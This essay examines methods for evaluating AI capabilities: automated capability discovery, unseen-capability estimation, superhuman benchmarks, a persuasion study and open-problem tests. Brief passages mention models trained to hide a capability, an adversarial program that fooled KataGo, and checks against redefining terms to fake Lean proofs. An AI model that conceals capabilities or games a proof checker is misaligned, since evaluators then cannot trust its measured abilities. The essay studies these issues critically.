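The method keeps an archive of tasks that initially holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the proposer receives the code of an earlier task that the subject passed, summaries of some others, and an instruction to come up with something new. It responds with a *task family*, a short program containing two instances of a task, instructions for the subject, and a scoring rule that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The proposer must also state which capability the task measures and how hard people would find it.

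Before the task goes any further, the software tries it on the subject and sends the result back to the proposer, which can correct mistakes or change the difficulty. This can happen up to five times.

The next step is a novelty filter. The software turns the task's description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and uses them to find the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then compares the new task with those five and decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". GPT-4o may consider the topic, the difficulty, the capability and whether the subject succeeded. If the task is not interestingly new, the software discards it.

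The subject model attempts the task five times, writing out its reasoning each time, and passes if it succeeds in at least three attempts (60%). This is a fairly loose definition of a capability, since a model that solves a task only 40% of the time has a 32% chance of passing.

When a task has a single correct answer, the proposer's program can check it. For stories, arguments and designs, the program sends the answer to GPT-4o, which judges it with a yes or no. After the run, the software groups similar tasks, and a language model names the groups, picks out surprising successes and failures, and writes a report.

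### What the search found in GPT-4o

In the main experiment, GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. After 5,000 rounds, 1,330 task families had passed the novelty filter, and they fell into 25 groups. The run cost $450, which is 9 cents a round or 34 cents for each task family kept. By its own scoring, GPT-4o passed about 89% of them. These are seven of the groups:

| Group of tasks | Task families | Passed |
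|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |
| Puzzles in logic, language and geometry | 104 | 70.2% |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5% |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95.0% |
| Dialogue and social situations | 61 | 100% |
| Legal interpretation and drafting | 41 | 100% |
| Recipes | 32 | 100% |

The perfect scores are in subjects where a program can rarely check the answer. The table doesn't show whether GPT-4o is excellent at legal drafting or whether GPT-4o, as the judge, accepts weak answers.

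Someone then has to find the interesting ones among the 1,330 results. Lu and colleagues first asked survey participants which results surprised them, but the participants chose about 37%, far too many to be useful. The model's predictions of what would surprise people were no better. In the end, experts again selected the examples by hand, but this time readers can look up the rest because the researchers published the whole archive.

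Some of the chosen examples are convincing. In one task, the model has to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. The correct result is 12, but GPT-4o answered 10.

Others are less clear. One task gives the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and asks for three changes in order: reverse the words, capitalise the first letter of each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o's answer begins with "Dog", and Lu and colleagues count this as a failure to carry out the last step. But after the second step the word is "Dog", not "dog", so following the three steps literally gives exactly what GPT-4o wrote.

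One success has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues describe a riddle about five houses as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. The version in their appendix has the same 15 clues and solution as the "zebra puzzle", which *Life International* published in 1962 and many websites have since copied. The 17-clue variant may be a different puzzle, but GPT-4o could have answered the one in the appendix from memory.

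### How far to trust the scoring

Lu and colleagues checked the tasks and the scores with a survey of people who had used language models before. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether the model's answers were correct, and comparing the automatic scores with these judgements gave an F1 score of 0.86. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, reported 0.9.

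F1 combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the answers passed by the judge that people also accept, and *recall* is the share of the answers accepted by people that the judge also passes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the judge passes 104 answers, people accept 96, and 86 answers are in both groups, the judge's precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.86.

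F1 ignores the answers that both the judge and people reject, so it can be high when most answers are correct. A judge that passes every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of answers that people accept. If people accept 75% of the answers, this judge has an F1 of 0.86 even though it catches no wrong answers. How much better ACD's judge is depends on how many wrong answers it catches, which F1 alone doesn't show. Lu and colleagues say that their judge errs slightly towards passing answers.

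More worryingly, the share of answers that people accepted fell steeply as the tasks became harder, while the share that the judge passed hardly changed. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated very difficult. People's judgments aren't a reliable standard on those tasks either. Participants had at most two minutes per task and earned 25 cents a task. Their average pay of $15.79 an hour implies that they spent about one minute on each, which is too little time to check a proof. The scores are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where an unexpected capability would be most interesting.

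One of the successes that Lu and colleagues present in the main text illustrates the problem. The task describes three views of a solid object and asks for its shape:

- From the front, a triangle 3 units high sits on a "square base" with sides of 4 units.
- From the side, it is a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall, including the triangle.
- From above, it is a square with sides of 4 units.

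If the front view shows a square 4 units tall with a triangle 3 units tall on top, the object is 7 units tall. But the side view makes it 5 units tall, so no object fits the description.

GPT-4o's answer was a square pyramid, 3 units from base to apex, with a total height of 5. But a pyramid has only one height, and from the side it looks like a triangle, with no rectangle underneath. The answer repeated all the numbers in the question, although they don't fit a pyramid. On a generous reading, "square base" means the floor plan, and the views do fit together. The object is then a block 4 units wide, 4 deep and 2 tall, with a pyramid 3 units tall on top, for a total height of 5.

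The automatic judge should have marked either the task as faulty or the answer as wrong. Instead it passed the answer, and the researchers then chose it as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. We can't estimate from a single case how often this happens. But this one got past a novelty filter, the judge and a selection by hand, which is a reason to be cautious about the other successes that only the judge has checked.

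The judge also rejected some correct answers. An appendix gives two examples, the volume of a cone with its top cut off and the pair of solutions to a quadratic equation. This may be partly because the judge saw only what came after the word "Answer:", although the instructions for the first problem had asked for all the working.

Three further examples seem to contain a clerical error. In one, the instructions are for a cipher that replaces letters with colours, but GPT-4o's answer uses animals. Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow instructions, but the animal cipher encodes the message without error. The other two examples are successes in which the instructions and the answer concern different invented languages or species. Each task family has two instances, so the instructions for one instance probably appear beside the answer to the other, in which case the cipher was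 also a success.

### How the map depends on the proposer

Lu and colleagues repeated the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the proposer and GPT-4o still as the subject. In this run, 2,873 task families passed the filter, more than twice as many as in the first, and they formed 46 groups. GPT-4o made the novelty decisions in both runs, so the difference came from the proposals. Claude's proposals covered most of the same areas as GPT-4o's and included some stranger tasks, such as designing a language for an alien species that perceives the world by echolocation.

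Both runs tested the same model, GPT-4o, so the number of tasks found can't measure how much it can do. It is also unclear whether the extra tasks are extra capabilities. Nine of the 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. A model that can write a story and follow a theme can probably do most of these tasks without any skill in quantum physics.

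In another experiment, GPT-4o proposed tasks for Llama3-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. The search found 1,395 task families in broadly the same areas as before, but Llama's results were much worse in some of them, and it passed only 28% of the puzzles. Lu and colleagues also ran the search from three different random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and got similar spreads of tasks, which they call a stable "capability signature" of the model under test. However, the areas stayed much the same when the tested model changed and shifted noticeably when the proposer changed. The spread of tasks is therefore at least as much a signature of the proposer, and most of the information about the tested model is in the pass rates.

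Lu and colleagues recommend using several proposers. This should help, but it won't remove blind spots the proposers share, and models trained on similar text probably share many. ACD also had no tasks with images or multi-turn conversations.

Later work has made the search more systematic by narrowing it. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a language model divides a subject such as mathematics into capabilities and writes problems for each, and an algorithm chooses which capabilities to test next. To check the problems, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write new ones for capabilities covered by MATH, an existing set of competition problems. For both models they tested, scores varied more between capabilities on the new problems than on MATH. The researchers take this as a sign that the new problems cover a broader range of types and difficulties. Faulty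 problems could also make scores vary more, so the answers need checking too. Someone still has to name the subject first, so the method could find an unlisted skill within mathematics but would not come across the forged prescriptions.

### Corbet's butterflies

Any search eventually has to stop, and the evaluator wants to know how much is left to find. Biologists faced this problem long before language models existed.

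In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species only once each, 74 species twice, 44 species three times, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch if he went back for another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer, in the form that Good and Toulmin later worked out:

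118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + 20 − 19 + 20 − 15 + 12 − 14 + 6 − 12 + 6 = 75

It seems odd that anyone could learn about species they have never seen by alternately adding and subtracting the ones they have. The reason lies in how chance catches work. Suppose Corbet catches a certain species λ times on average in two years, and each catch is independent of the others. The probability that he catches it exactly i times is then

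e^(−λ) λ^i / i!

He adds the species to his list on the second trip if he missed it on the first and catches it on the second. If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the probability of this is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

The expression in brackets can also be written as an infinite sum:

1 − e^(−λt) = λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …

Multiply each term by e^(−λ). The first becomes t times the probability of catching the species exactly once on the first trip, the second becomes t² times the probability of catching it exactly twice, and so on. Adding up over all species turns these probabilities into expected numbers of species, and Corbet's table contains estimates of those. With Φᵢ for the number of species caught i times, the expected number of new species is

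U = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For two more years, t is 1 and the formula gives Corbet's 75. For one more year, t is ½ and the formula gives about 45. The second extra year therefore adds only about 30 new species, because the ones that are easier to find will already be on the list.

The formula becomes unreliable when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t grow quickly. For four more years, t is 2, and the last term is 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608. The formula then predicts 8,388 new species. Without the last column, which records just six species, it predicts −188,220.

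Statisticians stabilize the formula by giving less weight to the later terms. In the 1970s, Efron and Thisted used such a version on Shakespeare's works, treating each different word as a species. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), they concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his known writings. Orlitsky and colleagues later proved that, with n observations, a good method can predict up to t equal to some multiple of the logarithm of n, and that beyond this limit no method works for every possible population. The multiple depends on how much error is acceptable, but the logarithm grows so slowly that going from a thousand observations to a million only doubles it.

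### Counting the theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the idea to language models. If a model names some theorems thousands of times and others only once, it can presumably name others that have not come up yet. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, for example to list 20 theorems.
2. Check each name against outside sources and throw out the invented ones.
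3. Merge different names for the same theorem, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new ones would appear if the questioning went on t times as long, and add them to the number already seen.

The estimate in the last step is the butterfly formula with reduced weights:

N_unseen(t) = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k, where h_s = −(−t)^s × P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

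Here n_s is the number of theorems that appeared s times. The last factor is the probability of at least s successes in k trials, if each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t+1). It shrinks as s grows, which offsets the growth of t^s. The formula ignores theorems that appeared more than k times, and for most models k was 8.

Li and colleagues set t to 100 and tested nine models. These are the results for seven of them. "Theorems" are entries with that word in their names, while "all concepts" also includes laws, lemmas, formulas and so on.

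| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total of theorems | Estimated total of all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2,640 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 478 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 293 |

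Li and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, which is consistent with its having had more training data. The rest of the table doesn't fit this reasoning. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop has a higher estimated total than GPT-4o and more than six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One possible explanation is that Claude received fewer requests. Li and colleagues write that they asked every model for theorems 30,000 times, but their counts suggest otherwise. Claude's most frequent theorem appears 5,008 times, and the next three appear 4,994 times each. DeepSeek-V3's most frequent theorem appears 29,999 times and Gemini's 30,000 times. If Claude, like those two, included its most frequent theorems in nearly every list, it probably received about 5,000 requests. In the parallel test on human diseases, its counts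 suggest about 1,100 requests instead of 3,000.

A smaller budget can't be the main reason, though. DeepSeek-V3 apparently had the full 30,000 requests and still got an estimate of only 241. It wrote nearly the same list every time, so its roughly 570,000 valid names included only 148 distinct ones. The larger Llama model produced fewer valid names, about 490,000, but 1,432 were distinct.

KnowSum therefore seems to measure mostly how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having. The small Llama gave 770 different answers, while DeepSeek-V3 gave seven, for an estimated total of ten. DeepSeek-V3 surely knows of more than ten jobs, and Li and colleagues treat this experiment as a measure of diversity. The theorem counts come from the same kind of data, so they call for the same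 caution in judging how much a model knows.

The estimate also depends on the prompt and the settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random word choice all raised the totals. Li and colleagues say that these changes improve access to the knowledge stored in the model, which is plausible. But the model's parameters stayed the same, so an estimate that changes with the prompt can't be the total amount stored there. It is closer to the number of theorems the model would eventually produce with that prompt. Corbet's estimate was limited in the same way. If he had baited every trap with fruit, his table would not have included butterflies that never feed on fruit.

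### How far the estimate can reach

Even as estimates for a single prompt, the figures are unreliable. For Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, the estimated number of theorems is larger than the estimated number of mathematical concepts, even though every theorem is a mathematical concept. Similarly, the estimates for a small Mistral model are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total.

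The likely cause is the choice of t = 100. Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained, and the predictions were very accurate. But these tests went only as far as t = 3. On the theoretical side, Orlitsky and colleagues give a bound on the squared error, measured against the largest possible number of new finds. Leaving aside a constant factor, it is

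1 / n^(1/t).

For 600,000 names, the bound is about 0.01 at t = 3 and 0.88 at t = 100. Always predicting half the maximum, without using the data, would never give an error above 0.25. The bound is for the worst case, and real lists of theorems may be easier to predict. Still, the theory doesn't justify trusting the figures at t = 100, and nobody has tested the method there.

The weights make the estimate fragile. With k = 8 and t = 100, the formula multiplies the number of theorems seen once by about 7.7, those seen twice by −26, those seen three times by 52 and those seen four times by −65. If a single theorem happens to appear four times instead of three, the estimated total falls by more than 100.

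For a fixed k, the estimate levels off as t grows because the weights in the formula approach fixed numbers (8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1 when k is 8). This would happen even with a model that could name new theorems forever. So the leveling off at around t = 80, which Li and colleagues use to defend t = 100, doesn't show that the models were running out of theorems.

The checking in step 2 also has gaps. "List of Theorems" and "Theorem" are among the Mistral model's most frequent "theorems" that passed the check, presumably because Wikipedia has pages with those titles. A model that can name a theorem may also be unable to state it, let alone use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to knowledge that comes in countable items.

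A more direct way to compare what two models know about theorems is to test them on a random sample. KnowSum's reference databases contain 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name. An evaluator could draw 200 of these, ask each model to state them, and have a mathematician mark the answers. That would estimate the share each model knows to within about seven percentage points, regardless of how repetitive the model is when asked for a list. But this method requires an existing list. KnowSum's approach is most attractive where no list exists, which also makes its results hard to check.

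### Why a novelty rate does not measure coverage

After 5,000 rounds of ACD, about 20% of the proposals were still passing the novelty filter. Lu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the search had not yet uncovered everything GPT-4o could do. But the 20% rate doesn't imply that the search had covered 80% of the model's capabilities, or that the next task would have a 20% chance of revealing a new one.

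The second conclusion resembles a real method, the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the chance that the next observation will be new to be the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee implying that, with 5,000 observations, the estimate will be within about seven percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. But the guarantee holds only if the observations are independent draws from the same population. ACD's proposals don't meet this condition, because in every round the proposer sees some of the earlier tasks, is told to do something different, and revises its idea after seeing how the subject did. A proposer steered away from earlier tasks will produce plenty of new ones, but we can infer little from their number about how common new tasks are.

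The rate also depends on what counts as new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to short pieces of text produced by language models, grouped by the words they share. When the grouping is fine, nearly every piece forms its own group, so the estimated chance that the next piece will be new stays close to 100% however many pieces the researchers collect. In ACD, GPT-4o decides what is new. If it accepts quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling as separate tasks, ACD will never run out of new tasks.

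A low novelty rate would be no easier to interpret. Suppose a proposer could generate only word puzzles. After a few thousand rounds it would start to repeat itself, and the rate would fall towards zero. An evaluator might then conclude that the search was nearly complete, even though it had never included music, law or code.

To measure coverage, an evaluator needs to know of some capabilities that the search is given no information about. One way would be to use models like those of Hofstätter and colleagues, who trained models to hide a known capability. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to have 20 unusual skills, such as converting dates into an obscure calendar, and runs the search without any hint of them. If the search finds six, it has found 30% of the planted skills. This figure would apply only to similar skills, and people would have to think of the skills before planting them,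 so it can't show how many capabilities remain that nobody has thought of. But evaluators could use this test to compare two search methods, or to check whether a second proposer or another 5,000 rounds finds more of the planted skills.

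## Superhuman results that can be checked

Automated search is least reliable on hard tasks, where neither a language model acting as judge nor a survey participant with only a minute can tell whether an answer is right. In some fields, however, people can check results that no person could have produced, so evaluators can look for superhuman abilities there.

### What "superhuman" means

"Superhuman" means better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions, including the time and tools each side has. Even a pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication. Suppose the hospital's language model finds 95% of the dangerous drug combinations in a set of old prescriptions, while junior doctors find 85% and pharmacists find 97%. The model is superhuman compared with junior doctors but not with pharmacists. If the pharmacists had to work without their reference database,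 the model might beat them too.

Average performance also doesn't measure the worst case. Burden imagined a Deep Blue that beats a champion but loses to an amateur, and something similar has happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays better than any professional. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was not good at Go in general. It made KataGo blunder by using a strategy that human experts could learn and use without a computer.

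Doing a human task better or faster is different from doing something no human has done. A model that translates a thousand letters in an hour is faster than any translator, but a translator can still grade any one of the translations. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, there is no human score to compare it with, so the evaluator has to establish that the proof is correct and that nobody had found it before.

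A model can also be superhuman at the task it was trained on without being much use. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with models at guessing the next word or word fragment of a text. One experiment measured how often the first guess was right, and the other how much probability each side gave to the text that followed. In both, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was poor at most of the jobs people now give to language models. Next-word prediction is only a proxy for those jobs, so a superhuman score on it doesn't show that a model can do them well.

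### Checking what you could not have done

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. Earlier attempts to find a map that breaks this rule had all failed, but a computer algebra program can check a proposed one by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

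*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists other outcomes that can score a model without a person judging each answer, including game results, running code and accepted formal proofs. A game is the simplest case, because a spectator who doesn't understand the moves can still see who won.

Later events can test a model's forecasts, but only if there are many of them. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and a model forecasts 70% while a panel of experts forecasts 60%. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score would average 0.21 and the experts' 0.22 (lower is better). That gap would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent forecasts.

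Laboratory experiments can test predictions about nature. CASP, a long-running competition in predicting protein shapes, uses proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. But experiments are slow and expensive, and someone has to choose which predictions to test. Running a program is much cheaper. Anyone can time a new sorting program and check that it is faster than the old one, but a finite set of tests may miss inputs on which it fails, just as incomplete fixes passed lax tests on SWE-bench Pro.

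A formal proof covers every case at once. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A person who doesn't understand the proof can run the check. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, according to a SiliconANGLE (2026) report on ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

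### A measured effect on people

Experimenters can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, and the institute paid for the study.

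In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy proposal. The software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, prompted to argue by presenting information.

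Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of skilled opponents, because outperforming unskilled people would have meant little. The selected laypeople in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

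| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI's results in the coaching experiment alone. On the same basis, the AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' own scores improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

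When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Normally the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI was therefore superhuman at persuading people by text when its output was not limited, but there is no sign that it was better at equal speed and length. The unlimited comparison is the relevant one for someone running a campaign, who would have no reason to slow the AI down, while the limited one is more useful for judging whether the models understand people better than a champion debater does.

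The interface may have widened the gap a little. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of their messages. Canvassers also usually work face to face, where they might do better.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more on average after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's effect was about three times as large, although the canvassers' figure is uncertain (1.5p to 11.6p).

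These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the human persuaders.

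The measurements show who changed more minds but don't establish who had the better case. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when limited to human speed and length. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also could not tell which persuaders were making things up, as their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

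### Questions that nobody has answered

Most of these checks need a human opponent or a known outcome. To look for results that no human has achieved, evaluators can give models unsolved problems. These problems have no published answer for a model to remember, and a correct solution is useful whatever it shows about the model. But the evaluator has no answer key.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about three million questions from 80 sites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They used simple rules to remove 99% of them, keeping only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people cared about them. A language model then attempted each remaining question, and another judged whether the question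 was clear, answerable and difficult. That left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500.

Nie and colleagues built automatic validators out of language models to screen the answers. The main one makes three checks. It guesses the question from the answer and compares the guess with the real question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and a single "no" rejects the answer.

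OpenAI's o3-pro did best at the time of release, with passing answers to 75 of the 500 questions, or 15%. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one passing answer. Human experts were able to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten. They checked 46 of o3-pro's 75 passing answers and accepted four, so between four and 33 of the 75 are correct, or 0.8% to 6.6% of all 500 questions. The true number is probably nearer the low end, though Nie and colleagues point out that wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones, so the experts' sample leans towards failures.

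A test on questions with known answers, from Humanity's Last Exam, helps to explain why so few held up. The validator passed about 34% of the correct answers, and 31% of the answers it passed were correct. These figures imply that it also passed about 11% of the wrong answers. At these rates, a smaller share of the passing answers will be correct on harder questions, because the model gets fewer right. If a model gets 10 of 500 harder questions right, the validator should pass three or four of the correct answers and about 55 of the 490 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the passing answers will be correct.

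Validators were no better at ranking models. When Nie and colleagues had six validators of different strength rank the same models, the order varied erratically, and several models ranked first under one validator and far lower under another. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own developer's models. Most of the false answers that passed validation would also have fooled a hurried reader, and they often cited references that don't exist.

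An unanswered question isn't always difficult, either. Some of the 500 questions ask for the title of a half-remembered novel, which a model with a search engine might find in a minute. The ten verified answers included one about old computers and one from a programming site. The answers were useful to the people who had asked, but a specialist who had seen the questions might have answered them years earlier.

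### Problems of known importance

Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with both weaknesses when they built FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had criticised their use as a benchmark because many are obscure and turn out to be easy once somebody looks at them. For this test he picked the ones he thought hardest and most interesting from 652 still unsolved. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a human had found it.

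A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, and Lean checks the proof. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the exact statement it was given, which prevents tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It disproved problem 74, about the colouring of infinite graphs, for $218 and proved problem 126, about prime factors, for $247.

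Astra was unreleased, so the software charged it at an older model's prices, which let each attempt spend nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disqualified a third solution, which had cost $405. But the model had also been shown the wrong balance while it worked, and might have spent its budget differently if the balance had been correct.

They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of solved problems to five:

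| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

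A company's announcement is harder to interpret than a test like this. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that companies publish successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* makes the same complaint about the August results. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. The FrontierMath Erdős results include the 66 failures. The official run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, and finding all five solutions cost over $220,000.

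### Problems solved last month

Researchers can also use problems that were solved only very recently. The evaluator knows that each problem can be solved, and a model trained before the solution appeared can't have learned it. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, October 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems solved during 2026 and 90 that remained open, and states all of them in Lean.

They tested seven AI agents on 50 of these problems, 40 solved and ten open, with three hours for each. Without any literature, the agents proved between zero and seven of the 40. With only material published before 6 January 2026, they did no better overall. With the live web, the best agent proved 27, but 167 of the agents' 181 successes came after the agent had fetched a published solution. On Erdős problem 152, for example, all 28 attempts without the live web failed, while 11 of the 14 with it succeeded,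 each after the agent had opened the problem's web page or a discussion that linked to the proof.

Without web access, the agents also succeeded mostly on the easier problems. Across the two conditions in which they could not access the published solutions, they produced 53 proofs, and 44 of these were for the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions.

Dates alone don't rule out contamination. In 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and in 46 of those an OpenAI model was involved. A later OpenAI model might have learned from that work before anyone published it. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a stricter count for each model, excluding problems solved by related models or before its training ended. GPT-6.1-sol, the agent that solved seven of the 40 problems, solved four of the 15 that remained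 after these exclusions.

### What failure on an open problem means

Failure on these same 55 problems may be only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve them. AI systems had already supplied the main ideas for half the collection, yet the agents, given three hours and one attempt, rediscovered hardly any of those ideas. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models usually stopped within about four minutes. When Yao and colleagues kept restarting them until the three hours were up, Claude's total without the web rose from none to four, and GPT-6.1-sol's rose from two to seven.

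A model may also find the right argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. Some open problems may have no solution, because a conjecture can be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Another Epoch AI collection asks for concrete objects such as graphs, and its organisers estimate that between 10% and 40% of the requested objects don't exist.

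Success is easier to interpret, but a score based on a few successes can vary a lot between runs. If the proportions in the table of five problems were Astra's true chances, a single run with the larger budgets would solve between two and five of them, and about three on average. On its own, the official result of two for Astra and none for each of the others could easily be luck. The repeated attempts are better evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and a model equally good at those two would very probably have solved at least one of them in its official run.

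Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. Bloom chose problems that he expected to be hard to solve, but by 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 as solved, 12 more than Astra had solved in the earlier attempts. OpenAI had solved many of them in a single release that month. The 3% figure from August accurately described what five models did for $300 a problem, but it was a poor predictor of what would still be unsolved by the winter.

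Later models may also learn each solution in training, which spoils the test for them. Adamczewski and Bloom plan to remove the solved problems and compare models on the rest. But this removes the problems that distinguished the models. Every model, including Astra, scores zero on the 51 problems that were still open in late October. A future model that scores 2% on those 51 may be far better than Astra was when it scored 3% on the original 68.

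### Who checks the proofs, and who gets the credit

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Mathematicians would have to take the time to read those results to check them.

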